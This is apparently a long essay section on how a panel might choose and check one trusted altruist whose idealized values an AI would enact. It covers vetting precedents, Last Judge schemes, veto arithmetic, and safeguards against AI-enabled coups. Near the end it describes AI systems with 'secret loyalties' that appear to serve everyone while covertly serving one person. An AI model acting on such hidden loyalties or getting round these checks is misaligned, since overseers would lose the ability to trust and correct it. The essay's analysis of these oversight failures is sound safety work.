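The title is awarded for what someone did, and some of its holders would be surprising moral authorities. Oskar Schindler was a Nazi party member who had gone to Kraków to make money from the war. The Polish writer Zofia Kossak helped organize the rescue of Jews, and in 1942 she wrote a leaflet insisting that Catholics had a duty to protest against the murder of Jews. In the same leaflet, she called Jews the enemies of Poland. She was undoubtedly courageous, but it would be hard to predict what she would have wanted for Jews after centuries of reflection.

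The list also leaves out people who would have helped but never had the chance. In 2000, Federico Varese and Meir Yaish found that people were much more likely to rescue someone if they were asked directly for help. A panel that considered only proven rescuers would be choosing partly by luck, though that would be acceptable if it needed only one person.

### Nuclear weapons crews

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program decides who may work with nuclear weapons. A commander reviews each candidate's medical, personnel and security records, and after that supervisors, doctors and colleagues must report anything that casts doubt on the person, such as heavy drinking or money trouble. Between 1975 and 1990 the military withdrew certification from 2.5% to 5% of these people each year. At 4% a year, about a third of a group that passed the first screening would lose certification within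 ten years. Many people lost it over drugs, alcohol or health, so the program detects instability more often than bad values, but the withdrawal rate is still a good reason not to rely on a single check.

Even people who keep their certification can't act alone. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. If 1 officer in 1,000 were willing to launch without an order, and the officers' faults were independent, only one pair in a million would consist of two such officers. But colleagues often share their faults. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 launch officers at one base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about the cheating.

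The program also doesn't cover the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The trusted person would be in the president's position, so the most carefully designed screening system in this section offers no precedent for the role.

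### Screening out the malevolent

A panel could try to exclude the worst candidates without identifying the best. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose screening for four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They would screen heads of government, company bosses, the first people whose brains are copied onto a computer, and anyone whose feedback shapes increasingly capable AI systems, as in iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme closely related to HCH.

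They argue that the most dangerous people tend to escape diagnosis. Psychiatrists mostly see people whose lives have gone wrong or who have committed crimes, and a callous person with good self-control avoids both. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised has one group of items for traits such as cruelty and lack of guilt, and another for traits such as impulsiveness and quick anger. Someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second may be more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, despite getting a lower total score.

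Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that a clever person can't manipulate. Former colleagues can give evidence, but a candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain imaging might reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, but researchers would probably develop such a test on diagnosed psychopaths, who are the wrong group to learn from. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge political problems: a government could use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths, and people may think it unfair to judge someone by an inborn trait rather than by their actions.

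The best argument for the proposal is that a test everyone trusted would produce agreement, because everyone would learn the result together and know that others had learned it too. Many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but an accusation without objective evidence looked like slander and could get the accuser killed. Althaus and Baumann compare the testing to a security clearance, for which officials may interview a candidate's former spouses and neighbours and read their psychiatric records. People accept such intrusions when enough is at stake.

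About four years later, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* reported little progress. It suggested starting with organizations in the effective altruism movement, because their programmes offer money and prestige that attract people willing to exaggerate their altruism. A psychologist who had written a doctoral thesis on the problem replied in the comments that harder-to-fake measures are also much noisier, so the easily faked ones usually predict individual behaviour better. Another commenter hoped to combine several noisy measures, such as changes in pupil size and reactions to sudden sounds, provided their errors were unrelated. If each test correlated at 0.1 with malevolence, it would take ten to match one questionnaire with a correlation of 0.3. Using the ten tests would be worthwhile if candidates could fake the questionnaire but not the tests.

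Nobody seems to have put a manipulation-proof test into use since. The proposal's lead author has become more pessimistic about technical solutions and now puts more hope in investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a page by the career adviser 80,000 Hours, recommends working on the problem only "sometimes" because there are few good opportunities.

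Even a perfect test for these traits would pass sincere fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the leaders of fanatical movements as often narcissistic, but many of their followers as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Its survey asked 1,084 people whether, if hell didn't exist, someone should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11% to 14% agreed, and confirmed in separate answers that they meant forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. These are quick answers, not idealized judgments, but few of these people can be clinical sadists. A panel would also have to look for absolute certainty, hatred of outsiders and a willingness to use any means. The essay gives Martin Luther King as an example of strong conviction without these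 faults.

The table compares all six procedures.

| Procedure | What it verifies | Evidence | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's trials | Loyalty to the city under pressure | Conduct from childhood to fifty | The founders, then older guardians | Fanatics would pass |
| Yao's trial of Shun | Good conduct at home and in office | Three years of supervised responsibility | The reigning emperor | The candidate knows the prize |
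| Canonization | Heroic virtue over a lifetime | Testimony, writings and reported miracles | The pope | Possible only after death |
| Righteous Among the Nations | Rescue at personal risk, without payment | Survivors' testimony and documents | A commission | Certifies an act, not wider concern for others |
| Personnel Reliability Program | Stability and dependability | Records and continual reports | Military commanders | Leaves out the president |
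| Screening for malevolence | Absence of cruel and callous traits | Colleagues' reports, perhaps brain imaging | Employers, parties or governments | No test that resists manipulation |

### What counts as an altruist?

These institutions already had a standard when they began. The Church took it as given that faith was a virtue, and Yao that a son should be patient with his father. The panel has no such standard, because the trusted person's job is to work out what altruism requires.

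Suppose three finalists have made equal sacrifices. Ana has given nearly everything she earned to the world's poorest people. Ben has spent his life helping farm animals, because he thinks their suffering outweighs human poverty. Chen works on preventing human extinction, because he gives weight to the people who would otherwise never live. If idealization would lead all three to the same view, the panel can pick any of them. If it would not, the panel would be deciding how much animals matter by picking Ben.

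Yudkowsky considered in 2004 whether extrapolation should give more weight to wiser and kinder people. He objected that programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search are "taking over the world by proxy". He wouldn't want al-Qaeda programmers to extrapolate only the men they considered wise, so he couldn't claim that privilege for himself. He also argued that people can't ask which definition of wisdom they would choose if they were wiser, because they need the definition to know what "wiser" means. They have to start with something plainer, such as more knowledge and faster thought, and let the result improve the definition. Finally, he asked why we shouldn't idealize everyone if even the best people alive aren't good enough without idealization.

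The panel could answer the charge of circularity by saying that it doesn't need a complete theory. We can choose an honest accountant without knowing what the audit will find, and the panel could choose someone who cares about others and corrects their own mistakes without knowing what that person will conclude. This is a good answer, but nobody can check the trusted person's verdict the way a second accountant can check an audit against the same books. Many candidates would also meet such a modest standard, so the panel would still need some reason to choose Ana over Ben.

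### Who vets the panel?

Someone also has to choose the panel. In Book III of Plato's Republic, when Socrates warns the guardians against drunkenness, Glaucon says it would be ridiculous for a guardian to need a guardian. Han Fei raised a related problem for admirers of Yao and Shun, who praised Shun for settling quarrels among farmers and fishermen during Yao's reign. If Yao had been a perfect ruler, there would have been no quarrels to settle, so they couldn't call both men perfect. Similarly, a panel with good enough moral judgment to be sure of the right person would hardly need that person, and any other panel's choice is in doubt.

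The panel could escape this if recognizing good judgment is easier than having it, as people can recognize a great pianist without being able to play. But goodness may be harder to recognize than piano playing, even for good people. In 2000 Pope John Paul II, whom the Church declared a saint in 2014, made Theodore McCarrick archbishop of Washington despite warnings about McCarrick's sexual conduct. According to a 2020 Vatican report, the pope believed McCarrick's denial. The Church expelled McCarrick from the priesthood in 2019 for sexual abuse, including the abuse of minors.

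A simple model shows when a long chain of selectors would be a problem. Suppose good selectors make a good choice with probability *a*, bad selectors make one with probability *b*, and each choice becomes the selector for the next. If *q* is the chance that the current selector is good, then the chance that the next one is good is

a × q + b × (1 − q).

Suppose each person in a chain selects the next, and the chance of selecting a good person is *a* for a good selector and *b* for a bad one. However the chain starts, the chance that the latest person is good settles at b / (1 − a + b). If *a* is 95% and *b* is 50%, because bad selectors are careless, that chance is about 91%. If bad selectors deliberately choose people like themselves, so that *b* is only 5%, it is 50%. A long chain is therefore fairly safe when bad selectors are careless but very unsafe when they try to keep control.

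From 1268 the Republic of Venice chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating lotteries with votes, to make it hard for any faction to control the election. A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council, and another reduced them to 9. The 9 elected 40, a lottery cut the 40 to 12, the 12 elected 25, a lottery cut those to 9, the 9 elected 45, and a lottery cut the 45 to 11. The 11 elected 41, who elected the doge. Nobody could know early on whom to bribe, and Venice kept the system until the republic fell in 1797. A panel chosen this way would be hard for a faction to control. But everyone in the lotteries came from the same few noble families, so they could easily share a mistake, and someone had already decided which families were eligible.

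### Why not everyone?

If every choice of person is open to dispute, it may be simpler to include everyone. Yudkowsky argues for this on Arbital, because Alice can't expect Carol to prefer Alice's extrapolated volition to Bob's. He calls including everyone the obvious Schelling point, the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an option that people converge on without discussion because it stands out. For example, strangers who had to meet in New York might all go to Grand Central Station.

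It's easier to agree on a method while nobody knows the answer. Yudkowsky imagines two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let an AI adopt the other's number, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence, since each expects to be right. Naming a person, say Alice, removes much of that uncertainty, because everyone can guess from her religion, nationality and politics whose side she will end up on.

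Yudkowsky also has a rule for people who think they should own the world. He will listen to anyone's advice about what the AI should do, but he first deletes the adviser's own name from it. This stops people from nominating themselves directly, but they could still propose criteria that describe them.

Christiano replied that including every living person is also just one option. Others might want to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or every human who has ever lived. The rich might want weight to depend on current influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. Christiano doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point. He adds that if the aim is to prevent a fight, it is natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weight would give almost every researcher, investor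 and regulator involved a reason to fight, because they would lose most of their influence.

For example, the founder of an AI company might think she has a 10% chance of setting the AI's goal alone. Under equal weighting she gets one share in about eight billion. If she wants only a long and happy life, she can accept this, because a very powerful AI could give everyone that. But if she cares what the whole universe contains, she is giving up a chance 800 million times as large as her share. Christiano thinks preferences about the whole universe matter most from an altruist's point of view, and they almost always conflict, because satisfying any of them uses resources.

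In response, Yudkowsky added a defence of including only living people, on the grounds that they can protest or withdraw their support and the dead can't. He argued that the AI will still include the dead if most living people would want that on reflection. He includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who can't protest either, partly because their relatives might object and partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. These reasons are sensible, but they mix fairness with avoiding trouble, and Christiano argues that the two can lead to different weights.

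Christiano seems right that "everyone alive" has no unique claim. But his objection applies more strongly to trusting one person, because that gives everyone else no weight. People would have to accept the arrangement because they expected that person to treat them well, and those who care about more than their own lives would want to know who the person was.

People sometimes agree on a single judge without sharing a view of justice. In American labour disputes, a federal agency sends the employer and the union a list of seven arbitrators, and the two sides take turns striking names until one is left. Neither side has to think the remaining arbitrator is the best. But this works because there are only two sides. If eight billion people could each veto a candidate and one in a million did, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Governments could strike names on their citizens' behalf, but they would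 first have to agree on how many strikes to give China, Iceland and the company that built the AI.

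## Could the choice be checked before it became final?

People might find it easier to agree on how to test the result than on whom to choose. A candidate's past gives a panel only indirect evidence of what that person would want after idealization. But if an AI can work out what the person would want, people can review the answer before the AI acts on it.

Any check would have to come early. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), some developments that could concentrate power could also let whoever holds it lock in their views. Rulers have always had to worry that their supporters' loyalty would waver, but an AI could keep the same values permanently. Once such an AI started acting on a bad verdict, there might be nobody left who could correct it.

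### The Last Judge

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered whether programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before irreversibly launching their AI. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, which favors looking. But he also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Most people in the America of 1800 would have found something horrifying in the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky thought any good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us, so horror alone doesn't show that a verdict is wrong.

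Yudkowsky described a Last Judge, a person chosen for "tolerance and broad-mindedness", who would look at the outcome and either approve or reject it. The judge could stop the AI but couldn't adjust it. Yudkowsky would put the same limit on the programmers, because anyone who can correct the result bit by bit ends up with a future of their own design. Rejecting the outcome leaves humanity no worse off than before, assuming nobody else is about to launch something worse.

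Yudkowsky had everyone's extrapolated volition in mind, but a judge could also review the idealized verdict of one trusted person. Either review would be hard. In one of his examples, a future civilization lets infants develop however their infant minds prefer, so they never become human adults. The judge would see the weeping parents, read sophisticated moral philosophy defending the policy, and have to decide whether the policy was a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect to get ten such questions right himself.

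The judge would also need some way to see the outcome, which might be as large as a civilization. They would probably read a summary written by an AI. Bostrom has raised the possibility of asking a separate question-answering AI what the powerful one would do, which helps only if the two don't share a fault. Looking at the outcome in more detail could be dangerous because, according to Arbital, a simulated future could contain things that would hack the mind of anyone who examined them.

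### Checking and temptation

On Arbital, Yudkowsky returned to the ancient Greeks to explain why checking the result is dangerous. If they built an AI to carry out their extrapolated volition and looked at the result, they might be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle and throw it away. If they didn't look and the program had a fault, the AI might turn their world into paperclips. A check that lets people catch such a fault also lets them reject a good result because they dislike it.

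A panel that had chosen Maria would face the same temptation. If her verdict disappointed them, they could say she was the wrong choice and compute someone else's. With a thousand candidates on file, they could repeat this until they found a verdict they liked, and the result would depend more on the panel's values than on the candidates' altruism.

Yudkowsky called picking from repeated attempts gerrymandering and measured it in bits. Choosing among *n* results gives the chooser log₂ *n* bits of influence over the future, so three tries give about 1.6 bits and a thousand give about 10. He would allow roughly three tries. He thought a team whose first attempt failed should rethink its whole strategy before trying again, and that a team needing more than three attempts was incompetent.

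He later added a statistical reason on Arbital. If a project passes only after a dozen tries, the attempt that passes is probably the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden. A small model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a project is equally likely to be competent or hopeless, and that 90% of a competent project's results are good, compared with 1% of a hopeless project's. The judge approves 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones.

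| Attempt that first wins approval | Chance that the approved result is good |
|---|---|
| First | 88% |
| Second | 63% |
| Third | 30% |
| Fourth | 14% |

Each rejection makes it more likely that the project is hopeless, and a hopeless project that keeps trying will eventually get a bad result past the judge. On these numbers, even three tries is generous. A team that learned from each failure would do better than the model assumes, but it would need to know what the judge disliked, and it could then also tailor the next result to please the judge.

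To stop that information getting out, Arbital suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. The programmers would then learn only that the judge had refused. Because refusing would kill the judge, a refusal would be easy to believe, but an approval might only mean that the judge wanted to live. The arrangement works best with a judge who would die for strangers, so the panel would again be looking for an extreme altruist.

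### What would this mind do with unchecked power?

Yudkowsky's later scheme on Arbital replaces the living judge with more extrapolation. He worried that most people might be selfish even after idealization. For example, they might happily allow artificial people to be enslaved, as long as they themselves were among the owners.

The AI would first work out the coherent extrapolated volition of everyone on Earth. It would then extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and let them approve or reject the result but not change it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any mind that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's welfare or bother to work out what they want. The contributors would then vote on this fallback. If they rejected it too, the AI would shut down safely and people would have to reconsider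 what to do.

The AI would also edit the minds of the contributors it consulted. Some might realize that a check was coming and moderate their wishes just enough to pass, as a dishonest candidate would with a selection panel, so the AI would delete any worry about the check. It would also remove their thoughts about whether the fallback would suit them better, so that they judged only whether the result was too horrible to allow.

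The filter is the part of the scheme most useful for choosing a trusted person. Donation records, references and experiments with a few anonymous followers all leave a panel guessing what someone would do with absolute power. The filter tests this directly on a model of the person, who can't fake altruism for the test if they don't know about it. Because the AI has already idealized the minds being examined, the filter tests whether altruism survives power and idealization together.

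The check would have to be very accurate, though a good model might be accurate enough. Suppose 5% of candidates would make terrible use of the role, and the panel wants to meet the strictest standard worked out earlier, a risk of about 1 in 1,010. If a filter correctly classified 90% of these candidates and 90% of the others, someone who passed would still have a 1 in 172 chance of making terrible use of the role. At 99% accuracy, the chance would fall to 1 in 1,882, which meets the standard.

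Such accuracy would be hardest to reach for a single person. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. If the AI had to use simpler, non-conscious models, its predictions about individuals might become less accurate while its predictions about billions of people stayed reliable. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposal after idealization, without knowing whether a particular person would.

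The programmers would also need to settle what "care" means. After her two hundred small changes, Maria gave a stranger a fiftieth of the weight she gave a friend, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as caring about the stranger. A fanatic who would torture heretics to save their souls might insist that nobody cares about the heretics more. Someone who would end all life to prevent suffering might care intensely. A kind despot who never asked anyone's opinion could pass or fail, depending on how one reads Yudkowsky's wording. The programmers could write a stricter definition, but every clause they added would move more of the decision from the extrapolated minds to themselves.

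Yudkowsky defends the filter by arguing that the people it removes can't complain, because anyone who thinks it's fine to act unilaterally has no grounds for objecting when others exclude them unilaterally. This is a good reply to a would-be tyrant, but it doesn't answer the objection of someone whom a faulty model has misjudged.

A filter that worked would also weaken the case for relying on one altruist, because a project could use it to remove uncaring minds from a group of billions and consult everyone who was left. Those decent people might still disagree with each other, so a single altruist could give a more definite answer, but the project would have less reason to fear including everyone.

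### A judge with the same blind spot

A project could idealize the Last Judge too, so that the judge understood what they were judging. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg describes how this could fail. Suppose the designers want to consult an idealized Steve but misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is. Their procedure picks out something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. Once idealized, this thing understands what happened and knows it didn't start out human. It feels so uncomfortable about interfering in a human project that it approves a terrible result.

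Nobody else would step in. The real Steve hasn't noticed the problem, or he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI has no reason to object, because the faulty procedure helps define its goal.

Cederborg's more general point doesn't depend on the example of something too polite to use its veto, which sounds far-fetched. If designers use similar methods to idealize Maria and her judge, one mistaken assumption can spoil both. Cederborg argues that requiring each idealized person to approve of the procedure that produced them, as a safeguard, could make matters worse. A mind that noticed the mistake would withhold approval, so the requirement would favour minds that hadn't noticed. A living judge who had not gone through the procedure would escape this bias, but might not understand the verdict.

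People could also overrule the judge. If the answer kept coming back 0, a sensible team might conclude that the off switch was malfunctioning. If they believed a rival was about to launch something much worse, they might disable the switch and go ahead anyway. The team would have to define a malfunction before anyone saw a verdict, and they would still find it hard to keep to that definition under pressure.

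Cederborg does not reject the Last Judge, but he compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sane driver safer but is very dangerous for a driver who thinks it offers complete protection. It could also work like brakes that prevent a crash but let the driver reach a place where something far worse happens. A check that caught technical faults but missed bad character would make it more likely that a bad person's verdict took effect exactly as intended.

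### The arithmetic of several judges

A Last Judge is another trusted person whom someone has to choose. The judge has much less power than the person whose verdict they check, because a bad judge can approve a terrible verdict or block a good one but can't write a verdict. If the trusted person's verdict has a 10% chance of being terrible, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of approving a terrible verdict, the judge will approve a terrible verdict 1% of the time. People can also bribe or threaten a living judge before the decision, a danger that using a scanned person avoids.

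The panel could appoint five judges and give each a veto. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of being willing to approve a terrible verdict. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five would approve one is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

But they may share a fault. They might belong to one movement, or read the same misleading summary. Let *s* be the chance of a flaw that affects them all, *q* the chance that a judge is bad for reasons of their own, and *n* the number of judges. Then

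chance that every judge is bad = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

If *s* is 5%, the risk never falls below 5%, however many judges the panel appoints. The table compares the two cases, with each judge's total chance of being bad kept at 10%.

| Judges | All faults independent | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

If there is a 5% chance that the judges share a flaw, adding a second judge nearly halves the risk, and adding more reduces it very little. Cutting that chance to 1% would reduce the risk more than adding a thousand judges, so the panel should consist of people who are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, even if each is slightly less impressive.

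Vetoes also block good verdicts. Suppose each of five independent judges has a 10% chance of rejecting a good verdict, perhaps because it horrifies them, as it might have horrified an abolitionist of 1800. If any one judge can veto, a good verdict is blocked about 41% of the time. If a majority must reject it, that falls to about 1%.

| Rule | Terrible verdict passes | Good verdict blocked |
|---|---|---|
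| One judge decides | 10% | 10% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring unanimous approval does badly even when a terrible verdict would do far more harm than a good one would do good. Suppose nine verdicts in ten are good and worth 1, a blocked verdict is worth 0, and a terrible one that passes is worth −100. Requiring all five approvals is then worth 0.53 on average, compared with 0.82 for four and 0.81 for three. A 5% chance that all five judges share a flaw would lower each of these figures by about 0.5, far more than the difference between the best two rules.

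These calculations assume that each judge works as hard in a group as alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned a similar assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after experts urged American nuclear plants to hire more guards following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Extra guards can fail for the same reason, rely on each other to stay alert, or make managers feel safe enough to take more risks. Suppose each of the five judges would miss only 10% of terrible verdicts alone, but misses half because the other four are also looking. All five would then miss a terrible verdict about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for two judges who each miss only 10%.

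In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn reported some evidence of harmful side effects at American plants that had increased security. He also pointed out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, so such arguments only show that the number of guards needs careful thought. The number of judges needs careful thought too, and the calculations support using a few with different backgrounds who reach their answers separately, without knowing how the others voted.

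Each new judge is also one more insider. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A judge with a veto can't launch anything alone, but could leak the verdict or sell a refusal to someone who would lose if the choice were approved.

### Who controls the machinery?

Even perfect judges might not be enough, because whoever runs the computers could alter Maria's scan, change the summary that the judges read, or ignore their answer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) studies a closely related danger, in which the head of an AI project or a government uses advanced AI to seize power. It warns of "secret loyalties", where an AI appears to serve everyone while covertly serving one person.

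Several of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would carry over directly. They recommend that different teams control different stages of development and that more than one person review all the code, though they acknowledge that two people could still conspire to get bad code approved. They also recommend that engineers take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, store it in several safe places and check regularly that nobody has changed the model since. A panel could fingerprint Maria's scan on the day it was made and check it in the same way.

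They are more worried about having only one leading AI project. Outsiders would know too little to audit it, and the AI systems it used to audit itself might have the same secret loyalty. With several comparable projects, each could monitor the others' systems. This suggests that at least two independently built AIs should compute the trusted person's verdict. If they disagreed, either one of them would be faulty or the verdict would depend on details of the procedure that nobody had meant to affect it. Agreement would be good evidence against tampering but weaker evidence against a mistake both teams had made.

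Davidson and colleagues recommend that no individual in any centralized project have too much power to decide alone, perhaps with the legislature approving especially high-stakes decisions. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They add that some could not be removed by any one person, and that others would be harder to remove if their supporters had implemented them efficiently and argued for them convincingly.

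### Doing without a single judge

Other writers in 2026 reject putting any one party in charge. *All Watched Over* (2026) includes the AI itself among the parties that should not have control, and attributes America's success over 250 years to checks and balances rather than to saintly or brilliant presidents. The comparison applies less well to a permanent verdict than to a government, which can correct its mistakes later. No later election or court could undo the verdict, so all the checks would have to work before it took effect.

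The AI companies have made similar statements. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* aims for a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman add that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* opposes letting either a superintelligence or the few experts who control it decide what is best for humanity, arguing that people have no single objective answer to what makes the best life. Both companies would gain from selling AI to everyone, so their endorsement is weak evidence, but Meta's reason deserves an answer. An altruist could reply that they agree and would use the role to let people direct their own lives. But one person would still decide where each individual's freedom ends and how much of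 the universe each one gets.

A larger and more varied body could hold the veto. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments, set the pace of AI development. A similar body could act as Last Judge. If each of 1,000 members independently had a 30% chance of approving a terrible verdict, a majority would almost never approve it. An assembly would therefore be excellent protection against one judge's private vices, but much weaker protection against the shared prejudices of its time. For example, a representative assembly of Americans in 1800 would very probably have rejected American society as it was in 2000.

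Giving the judges less to approve would solve part of this problem. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted a much higher standard for acting on an extrapolated wish than for heeding an extrapolated warning. He imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That probably isn't enough reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An AI could similarly act at once when Maria warned that people would bitterly regret something, but wait for the judges before doing anything irreversible. The judges could then reject an irreversible plan without losing the rest of her advice. Maria's warnings would need limits too, because an AI that blocked everything she disapproved of could leave people with only one course of action.
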